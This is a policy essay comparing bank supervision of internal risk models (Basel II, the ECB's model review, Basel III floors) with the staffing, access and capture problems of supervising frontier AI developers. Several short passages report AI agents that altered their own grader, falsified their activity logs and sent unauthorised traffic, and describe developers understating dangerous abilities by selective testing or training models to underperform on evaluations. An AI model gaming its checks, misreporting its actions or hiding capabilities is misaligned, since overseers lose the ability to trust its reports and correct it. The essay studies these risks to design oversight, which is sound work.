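Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, examined large American loans made jointly by several banks. Only banks adopting Basel II had to report to the authorities their own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median of those reported for the same loan, using data on 15 of these banks and more than 7,500 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. The average loan had 18 participating banks, but only two or three reported estimates, so the median is often based on very few estimates.

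Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third. Differences between banks could reflect honest disagreement, so Plosser and Santos also checked whether each bank's estimates changed with its own capital, and found that they did. The link was stronger for loans to privately owned companies, about which outsiders know less.

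Among the banks that arranged the loans and had the most influence over the interest rate, those with little capital reported default probabilities that explained less of the variation in interest rates. These banks seem to have set their prices using information they left out of their reported estimates.

The study reveals little about approval because it mixes banks that already had permission with banks still in a parallel run. No American bank had completed its parallel run before the data end, so any approved banks in the sample were presumably foreign. If American banks also shaded their estimates, they did so before the estimates affected their requirement, perhaps because they expected the estimates to count soon.

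The German and American studies also differ on which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Capital requirements rise quickly with default probability when it is low and more slowly when it is high. Behn and colleagues infer that banks gain most by understating the risk of safe borrowers, and they find the largest bias among safe borrowers. Plosser and Santos infer from the same curve that banks must make bigger adjustments for risky borrowers to save the same capital, and they find the largest bias among risky borrowers. The same incentive can explain either pattern, so neither is strong evidence of motive. The link between bias and scarce capital is more convincing because both studies found it, as did Mariathasan and Merrouche.

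### The ECB's review of approved models

In 2016 the European Central Bank began a review of the models used by the banks it had supervised since November 2014. National supervisors had approved most of these models. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all banks under its direct supervision.

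Investigators used the same data requests and tests at every bank, and the ECB made its decisions in batches so it could compare them. The review covered nearly all approved models for market risk. There were too many credit models to examine them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform poorly. The credit results therefore probably make the average approved model look worse than it was.

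The review produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, and the ECB rated about 30% of them as severe. The table shows how often investigators made at least one severe finding.

| What investigators examined | Share with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Default probabilities for consumers and small businesses | 67% |
| Loss given default for the same borrowers | 95% |
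| Default probabilities and loss estimates for larger companies and banks | 96% |
| Methods for calculating value-at-risk | About 60% |
| Validation and governance of models for trading partners' defaults | 60% |

Some findings concerned documentation or data quality, and not every defect made risk look lower. Where an error led to too little capital, the ECB limited the model's use before the bank had repaired it, for instance by raising an estimate or requiring a more cautious calculation. Of its 253 decisions, 74% contained at least one such limit. It gave banks more than a year to make most of the repairs.

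The ECB estimated that these limits, together with model changes it approved during the investigations, would add about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, an increase of 12% for the models examined. Under Basel II's 8% minimum, banks would need €22 billion of capital to cover that increase. The increase lowered the median bank's ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets by about half a percentage point.

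Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) treated the €275 billion as the amount by which banks had understated their risk, and the ECB's own announcement partly supported that reading. If that is right, national supervisors had approved models that should have failed. But the ECB meant its limits to be cautious, so they may exceed the true error in some models. The total also includes the effect of model changes, some of which banks may have made in response to new rules.

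The ECB stressed that supervision had worked and concluded that banks could continue to use their models, provided they made the corrections. In the ECB's press release, Andrea Enria, then chair of its supervisory board, said the review confirmed that euro area banks could apply internal models consistently. The ECB also acknowledged that some findings arose because the rules had been unclear or national authorities had interpreted them differently.

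Settling the question would require knowing whether each defect existed when a supervisor approved the model. Some probably did. In every investigation of loss estimates for loans to consumers and small businesses, the ECB found fault with how the bank calculated its losses on loans that had already defaulted. An examiner can check that calculation before approval by sampling old loans and adding up what the bank recovered. Other models may have been sound at first and become less accurate as the bank's customers changed.

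Supervisors found the defects after approving the models, but slowly. A bank that received permission in 2007 could have used its model for a decade before an ECB team inspected it. EU law required supervisors to review each permission at least every three years, but the extent of the problems became clear only through a special project that used common tests.

The follow-up also supports the earlier case for specific standards. The ECB was more likely to order a bank to change a calculation if the rules prescribed it, as they did for the default rate, and more often told banks to document or justify their method if they could design it themselves.

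### Separating approval from the incentive to report low risk

None of these studies compares an approved model with the same model left unapproved. In German banks, approval meant both that a supervisor had accepted the model and that the bank could hold less capital by reporting less risk. That incentive could explain the lower estimates even if the supervisor's examination made the models better than they would otherwise have been.

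A cleaner test would need three groups of banks with similar loans:

| Does the estimate affect required capital? | Does a supervisor approve it first? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | German portfolios awaiting approval |
| Yes | No | None in these studies |
| Yes | Yes | German approved portfolios |

The German data include no banks that could use their own estimates without prior approval when money depended on them. Such banks would most resemble AI developers under SB 53, whose own findings determine their safeguards without prior approval. The data show that estimates were less reliable when money depended on them, even with approval. Critics of pre-approval can't use these data to determine whether the estimates would have been even less reliable without it.

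Comparisons between supervisors give some indirect evidence of the models' accuracy. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compares banks whose supervision the ECB took over with banks that stayed under their national supervisor. The ECB's banks had to hold more capital for loans to the same company. National supervisors had been treating larger banks more favourably, and the ECB ended this. A VoxEU column reports signs that internal models were more common in countries where banks were better placed to lobby their supervisor.

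These results suggest that the supervisor's independence affects the outcome, so approval and later checks probably have some effect. They don't prove that a stricter supervisor produces more accurate models. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks' models contained less information under the ECB, so treating banks equally may have made the models less accurate.

### Whether AI developers face a similar incentive

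An AI developer can have more to gain from a single favourable finding than a bank. In the earlier example, a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a model over 110 days, so each day of delay puts about $9 million of sales at risk. Halving the default estimate for the €1 billion loan book reduces the capital the bank needs by about €18 million, which saves it roughly €1.1 million a year at the funding costs assumed earlier. The developer may recover some of the delayed sales, but the difference is still very large.

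The bank studies also suggest where to expect bias. Banks understated risk most when they were short of capital. The equivalent AI developer would be one that is running out of money or has fallen behind a competitor, because a delay would hurt it most. The equivalent of a privately held borrower would be a test whose raw results nobody outside the company sees.

A developer could understate a model's dangerous abilities without falsifying anything. It could stop testing once the model scored below the threshold, but repeat any test that put the model above it. It could also train the model to do badly on the test questions without removing the underlying ability. The German loans are a warning about such training, because a measure that had predicted defaults reasonably well became less accurate after banks began to benefit from its results.

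Several differences weaken the comparison. Thousands of small errors can stay hidden in a loan book for years, while outsiders can test an AI model from the day of its release and embarrass a developer that called it harmless. Developers also like to advertise their models' abilities, and a high rating for hacking may attract security firms as customers.

A high rating doesn't always delay a release, either. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity and released it. The dispute that followed was about which safeguards the rating required. When a company writes both the test and the consequences, it can honestly report a high risk and still avoid most of those consequences by reading its own framework narrowly.

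Requiring official approval would probably strengthen the incentive. If a model over a threshold needed a six-month examination, developers would gain far more than they do today from a result just under the threshold. A supervisor should therefore expect developers' test results to become less reliable once its decisions depend on them, even if the tests were accurate when used only for research.

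### How Basel III reduced the role of models

The Basel Committee completed Basel III in December 2017. The final rules barred banks from using internal models for operational risk, where they had been freest to choose their own method. For credit risk, banks could still estimate default probabilities, but they could no longer estimate the loss given default for some types of borrower that rarely default. The ECB's review later found serious weaknesses in many of these loss estimates.

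The Committee also added a permanent output floor. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* explains that a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. In the earlier example, the standardised figure for the €1 billion loan book is €1,000 million, so the floor is €725 million, and 8% of that is €58 million.

The next table shows three estimates with the floor applied, using the current assumption that a bank loses 40% of a company loan when the borrower defaults. The figures are for a bank whose only business is its loan book.

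| Estimated default probability | Capital from the model | Capital after the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €65.6 million | €65.6 million |
| 0.5% | €49.5 million | €58.0 million |
| 0.35% | €41.8 million | €58.0 million |

If the true probability is 1% and the bank reports 0.5%, the floor reduces the shortfall from about €16 million to under €8 million. It also means that lowering the estimate below roughly 0.7% saves the bank nothing.

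An honest bank with very safe borrowers gets nothing for its model's accuracy, and it still has to pay for the model. In trading, banks have nearly stopped applying for model approval for this reason. The Committee's new rules for market risk, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), require each trading desk's model to pass demanding tests. Risk.net's *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB* describes banks weighing a guaranteed increase in costs against an uncertain saving of capital. One of the world's most important banks planned to stop using its market-risk models altogether.

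A later Risk.net article, *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, reports that the output floor was forcing large banks to consider abandoning their own models. *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction* reports that only four banks were known to be applying to use internal models for market risk as the new rules came into force.

Regulators wanted banks to rely less on models, so this is partly a success. But supervisors learn about a bank's methods by examining its applications, and they may lose that source of knowledge. The standardised approach can also go out of date. Its assumptions for trading risk draw on prices from the 2008 crisis, and a different kind of crisis could cause losses those assumptions don't cover.

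### Whether approval creates false confidence

Governor Newsom's worry about false security applies to approved bank models too. If people trust a model more because a supervisor has accepted it, they may take risks they would otherwise avoid. None of these studies measured trust directly, but some recorded how banks behaved after approval.

Mariathasan and Merrouche found that banks with little capital increased their dividends relative to their size after approval, while better-capitalised banks paid out less. Northern Rock's planned dividend increase fits this pattern. Approval may have made the people running weak banks feel safer. The owners of a fragile bank can also gain by taking money out before it fails, and approval may have given them the opportunity.

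The evidence that approved figures could mislead outsiders is better. In the same study, reported risk rose before a bank got into serious trouble only if the bank was not yet using its own estimates, so investors watching the official ratio would have had no warning about approved banks. The result has limits, because the study counts every bank recapitalised with public money as a failure, including some that might have survived without it.

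Banks in Germany charged higher interest on loans whose default probabilities they had put too low, so the banks themselves do not seem to have been misled in the same way. Any false confidence there would have been among depositors, investors and supervisors, who saw the reported estimates but usually not the interest rate on each loan.

Approval can also mislead people about a model's accuracy. Risk.net's *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB* reports that, under the new rules for trading, whether a model passes depends less on its quality than on the trading desk's strategy. A desk that carefully offsets its risks is left with small gains and losses, so even a slight error in the model can make it fail. A desk that takes more risk by betting on the direction of prices has more room for error, so it can pass with a less accurate model.

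The claim about false confidence is therefore plausible for banks, especially when people see only the approved figure. It is a weaker argument for leaving AI frameworks unapproved, because a published framework can also reassure people who never see the evidence behind it. The harm depends largely on what approval allows a firm to do. If a bank's approved estimate is half the true figure, the bank does less damage with an output floor than without one, however much its investors trust the estimate.

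## The staff, access and money a supervisor would need

A law like SB 53 needs officials who can receive documents and lawyers who can sue. An approval regime also needs people who can judge a safety test, the right to see the evidence behind it, and income that the developers can't withhold. A supervisor of five large developers would probably need 110 to 160 people.

### What each step of approval requires

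| Step | Who does the work | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | Scientists who know how tests go wrong, specialists in each danger, lawyers | Methods and results from several developers |
| Examining an application | Examiners who can read statistics, code and company records | Test results, logs, internal messages, interviews with staff |
| Rerunning tests | Engineers who can draw out abilities that the developer missed | The model with its safeguards off, and computing power |
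| Deciding | Senior officials who took no part in the examination | The examiners' report and the developer's reply |
| Following changes | A team that knows the developer well | Notices of changes, incident records, regular meetings |

The engineers who rerun tests will be the hardest to hire, because AI developers want the same people. Examiners who can trace a decision through a company's records are easier to find, since bank supervisors and auditors already train them.

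The ECB separates the examination of a bank's model from the decision to approve it. According to the ECB's *Internal model investigations*, supervisors draft a decision after the investigation, the Supervisory Board endorses it, and the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, can object before it becomes final. This takes longer, but the final decision doesn't rest with an examiner who has spent months among the bank's staff.

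Approvals also create work for later years. Many of the ECB's model investigations between 2021 and 2023 included checks on fixes it had ordered in its earlier review of approved models. An AI supervisor that attaches long lists of conditions to its approvals of frameworks will need staff to check that companies meet them.

### Bank supervisors' teams and fees

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups. These teams spend much of their time reading the bank's regular reports and meeting its staff, and sometimes examine one subject in depth, according to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017). In a meeting, a supervisor might ask an executive how they "got comfortable" with a decision, which can bring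 out doubts that a standard form would not record.

The ECB also uses standing teams, but sends separate teams to inspect banks. The ECB's *Public consultation on a draft guide to on-site inspections* explains that the head of an inspection is independent of the standing team. Inspectors can come from the ECB, national supervisors or the standing team, and the ECB can authorise outsiders to join them. Its inspection directorate has a division just for internal models and a network for working on them with national experts, according to an ECB presentation (2025). AI supervisors in several countries could share scarce specialists in a similar way.

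Even with borrowed staff, the ECB can't inspect everything. It supervises just over 100 banks, and since October 2026 it has reserved on-site model investigations mainly for higher risks, as Zawya reports.

Banks usually pay for their own supervision. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which oversees more than 3,000 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets, gets all its money from charges on them. The ECB also charges banks for its supervisory costs, which total more than €500 million a year. A bank has to pay even if it dislikes a finding, so it can't use these charges to pressure its supervisor the way a client can pressure a consultant.

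### The AI offices that exist

New York's DIGIT is the closest American counterpart to a bank supervisor, and it is very small. In September 2026 the governor announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the RAISE Act and that DIGIT planned to hire more people in the following months. The state's budget for the law is $10.4 million, which covers computer systems as well as staff, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua (*Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*).

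Large developers will pay the running costs. Under section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the department charges them "pro rata shares" of all direct and indirect costs, but the section doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company the section covers.

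A small office may be enough to handle the documents the RAISE Act requires. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, a yearly review of the framework and a report with each release. Five developers, each with a release every 110 days, would produce about 42 documents a year. If two officials spent two weeks on each document, the work would take 168 person-weeks a year, or about four full-time staff.

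DIGIT can get technical help from a new research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers reports that the centre, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, but they can study only what the companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. They could therefore attack the public version of a released model but couldn't demand a version without its filters.

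A separate unit in the state Attorney General's office will take developers to court. It was still hiring in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The table compares New York's bodies with those elsewhere, using older figures for the offices in Brussels, London and Washington.

| Body | Staff or money | Testing | Legal powers |
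|---|---|---|---|
| New York, DIGIT | First full-time hire in September 2026 | With help from Binghamton | Fines for failing to register or pay |
| New York, Binghamton centre | More than 80 scientists; $55 million | Yes, with public information | None |
| New York, Attorney General's AI unit | Hiring in November 2026 | No | Can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
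| California, Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Existing agencies | SB 53 provides for none | The Attorney General can sue |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Yes | Can demand evidence, and the Commission can restrict models |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Yes, if the developer agrees | None |
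| US CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Yes, if the developer agrees | None |

Only the EU has testers and legal powers in one institution. That institution's 125 staff also work on policy and other parts of the AI Act, which leaves far fewer than 125 to supervise the largest models. Britain has many testers, but they have no legal powers.

### An estimate for five developers

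At the Federal Reserve's ratio, standing teams for five developers would need 75 to 100 people. The ratio is only a rough guide. An AI developer has far fewer employees and lines of business than a large bank, which suggests that smaller teams would do. But an AI supervisor would lack the decades of experience and accepted measures of risk that bank supervisors have, and would have to work out much of its method as it went along.

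Reviews need more people on top of these teams, if the supervisor follows the ECB and keeps inspections separate. The number depends on how many reviews there are and how long each takes:

$$\text{full-time staff} = \frac{\text{reviews a year} \times \text{people on each} \times \text{weeks each}}{44}$$

The 44 is the number of weeks a person works each year after holidays and training. The estimate below uses the design suggested earlier, in which the supervisor approves each framework for two years, briefly checks every release, and examines a model at length only if it crosses a threshold or has abilities the approved tests don't cover. The 26 weeks come from the EU's limit for joint decisions on bank models, and the four weeks are close to the 30 days of access in the 2026 executive order. The team sizes, the 13 weeks and the share of releases that need a long examination are assumptions.

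| Work | Reviews a year | People on each | Weeks each | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each framework every two years | 2.5 | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| Checking every release | 16.6 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Examining one release in four at length | 4.1 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Total | | | | 36 |

The supervisor needs 111 to 136 people, including the standing teams. Standards writers, lawyers, security staff and managers might add another 25. The next table leaves out those 25 and changes one or two assumptions at a time.

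| Assumption changed | Review staff | Total with standing teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 111 to 136 |
| Each developer releases a model every 55 days | 57 | 132 to 157 |
| Every release gets a long examination | 73 | 148 to 173 |
| Both of these | 131 | 206 to 231 |
| Standing teams of five people | 36 | 61 |
| Ten developers instead of five | 72 | 222 to 272 |

Apart from the number of developers, the size of the standing teams affects staff numbers most. Reducing each team to five people would cut the total by 50 to 75, whereas doubling the number of releases would add only 21. If the supervisor examined every model at length, doubling releases would add 58. Opponents who say that officials can't keep up with AI are therefore mostly right about approving each model, but much less so about approving frameworks.

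Competitors often release models within weeks of each other. If all five did so in the same month, the short checks would occupy 30 people at once, compared with a yearly average of nine. The standing teams could lend staff for a few weeks, which is a reason not to make them too small.

Suppose the supervisor employs 150 people at $400,000 each per year, including offices and equipment. That costs $60 million a year, or $12 million per developer if five developers share it equally. The developer in the earlier example, which earns $1 billion in 110 days, would earn its share in about 32 hours. If the supervisor had to pay 40 of its specialists $1 million each to compete with the developers for staff, the total would rise to $84 million, excluding computing power.

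Large developers could easily afford this. If the $60 million were split equally, a company with revenue of $500 million would find it harder, because its $12 million share would take 2.4% of its revenue, so shares should rise with revenue. Hiring would be harder than raising the money, because civil-service pay scales rarely allow such salaries and few people have the right skills.

### What examiners need to see, and the security risk

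An examiner needs the results of all the developer's internal tests, including those the developer stopped or repeated. The examiner also needs access to the model without its refusals and filters, as in the draft standard for biological weapons.

Records of what AI agents did inside the company are just as important. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's account of the OpenAI incident. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Some agents had altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. An examiner should ask for logs from a separate system that the agents can't access and compare them with the company's own.

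A team could not realistically read all of these records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth. One person spending five minutes on each transcript would need almost seven years to read them all. Examiners will have to rely on search software, samples and the developer's help in finding relevant material, which gives the developer some control over what they see.

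Interviews can partly make up for this. Without managers in the room, an examiner could ask the people who ran a test which result worried them most, and then request the records behind the answer. The developer would also need to keep work conversations on systems that the supervisor can inspect, as financial firms must, although employees could still talk in person without leaving a record.

This much access could make the supervisor a target for thieves and spies who can't break into a developer, especially if it keeps copies of several companies' model weights. The supervisor can avoid most of that risk by testing models on the developer's own machines and taking away only the results. Its staff would need security clearance, and the developer could remove customers' names from the logs.

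If examiners test a model on the developer's machines, the developer could supply a weaker model than the one it plans to release. To detect this, examiners could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested with that of the released version. They would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the law could let the company withhold those unless the supervisor gave a specific reason for seeing them.

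### Wills's case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills argues for giving officials this kind of access and wide discretion to act on it. Wills proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model with computing power above a set threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and could then ask for more documents, observe meetings and interview staff. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

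Under Wills's plan, a developer gets permission to work by agreeing to let officials watch, whereas a bank must first show that its risk model meets minimum requirements. The plan could start sooner, since officials could begin learning before they finished writing standards. It also covers models that a company uses only internally.

In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervising an industry only if no other kind of regulation could do the job, the goal is important enough to justify the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could actually achieve it. Whether frontier AI meets the first condition is still open to dispute, because Illinois has yet to try its compulsory audits and no court has tested how far lawsuits will change developers' behaviour. Frontier AI plausibly meets the second. The third depends heavily on whom the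 supervisor can hire.

He also admits that discretion can become arbitrary and leave companies unsure how to comply. An official who can delay a launch without a written standard could favour one developer or punish another for criticising the government. It would be safer to let supervisors decide what to examine, but to require a published standard before they refuse permission. They would still need an emergency power for dangers that no standard covered.

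Supporters of permanent teams add that occasional inspections suit industries where most of the danger comes with a new product, whereas a bank can deteriorate at any time and an AI developer can create a new danger during training or internal use. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so a government can afford a dedicated team for each, which it could not do for thousands of smaller firms.

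The evidence that such a team would notice trouble is mixed. OpenAI's engineers had full access and took about two months to understand what they had seen. JPMorgan's supervisor received reports of broken limits throughout early 2012 and apparently didn't analyse them. A permanent team would need a duty to investigate certain events, such as any agent reaching the internet without authorisation, within a fixed time. Someone outside the team should check that the team does this.

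Wills concedes that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but thinks they can attract people by offering public service and real authority to make decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from leading developers, so this can work on a modest scale. Recruiting would be harder for a supervisor that needed dozens of such people quickly, or one that gave them responsibility without the power to decide.

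### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. If the companies fully keep these commitments, the evaluators could see more than any American official does today, and see it while a model is still in training.

Amodei pointed to bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan lacks three things that make bank supervision work: funding that the firm can't withdraw, a known series of steps from a supervisor's question to an order, and the power to act at the end of those steps. In October, they could not find a laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop any of its activities.

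They would have all participating developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body. An unresolved concern would go to a named executive, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of ability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. The developers could agree to all this by contract, without waiting for a law.

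Their precedent is the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. But a bank expelled from the clearing house lost a service it needed. AI developers share no such service, so a developer that disliked an order to stop would lose little by leaving the agreement, perhaps just when its competitors were about to overtake it.

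Private organisations set their own salaries, so they could pay embedded evaluators more than civil servants earn. The evaluators would depend on the company for information about as much as a supervisor would, but would have no legal right to demand it. Capture is the greater danger, because an evaluator who works beside the company's engineers every day, and whose employer needs the contract renewed, has good reasons to understate a serious problem. The common fund would remove some of that pressure, though the company could still influence which evaluators it let in.

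### Licensed private auditors

Private firms could also do the checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the UN panel's options include "regulatory markets", in which developers would buy oversight from private firms that the government licenses and supervises. These firms could hire quickly, pay market salaries and work in several countries. They could take over much of the work of the 36 review staff in the estimate above.

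Supporters hope competition would lead testing firms to develop better tests. It could if the government rewarded the most accurate firms, but a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of accuracy, and developers would have reason to choose the most lenient firm. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from the company while approving its accounts, and neither firm survived the accounting scandal.

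The government can reduce this danger by assigning auditors to developers, paying them from the common fund and repeating a sample of their tests. It could also plant known flaws in a test system and see which auditors find them. It needs capable testers of its own to do all of this. In the five-developer example, repeating one release check in ten would take only about one full-time person, but one person can't cover biology, hacking and containment, or stay skilled by watching others work.

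American aviation shows the risk of delegating too much. The regulator let Boeing check parts of its own aircraft, and two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Licensed auditors would be more independent than a manufacturer's own staff, but a supervisor that had stopped testing could find their conclusions just as hard to challenge. The supervisor should keep the final decision and enough testers to produce the evidence it would need to overrule an auditor.

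### Capture and the remedies bank supervisors use

A supervisor is captured when it starts to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. This can happen because an official hopes for a well-paid job at one of them, or, perhaps more often, because officials who spend years with a company's staff come to share their view of what is reasonable. Capture is hard for the public to notice because most of what a supervisor learns or decides not to pursue is confidential.

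Bank supervisors have several remedies, but some would work less well for AI.

| Remedy | Benefit | Limit for an AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Moving staff to another firm at least every five years | They don't grow loyal to one company | New staff need time to learn a developer's systems, and there are few developers to rotate among |
| Barring staff from joining a supervised firm for some years after they leave | A future salary is less likely to influence them | Specialists may refuse the job if it shuts them out of most of their field |
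| Examining the same subject at every firm together | A lenient team stands out | Developers use different tests, so results may be hard to compare |
| Choosing an inspection leader from outside the standing team | Someone without close ties to the firm writes the report | The leader still relies on the standing team for background |
| Giving two agencies overlapping duties | One may catch what the other excused | Both need the same scarce specialists, and more people have access to secrets |

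Joint examinations look the most useful for AI. With five developers, a single team could ask all five how they isolate their test machines and try the same methods of escape at each. The ban on later employment needs more care. A supervisor could pay former staff during the ban or limit it to the developer they had supervised, but a limited ban would leave them free to join that developer's competitors.

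More distance from the industry also has a drawback. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks' models became less informative after the ECB took over their supervision. An AI supervisor that moved its staff too often might likewise understand developers less well.

None of these remedies makes officials willing to use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI supervisor could publish how many applications it refused or limited each year, and how many developers changed a plan after an objection. A low number of refusals might mean developers prepared well, so an outside reviewer with access to the files would also have to read a sample of the approvals and judge whether the supervisor should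 have granted them.
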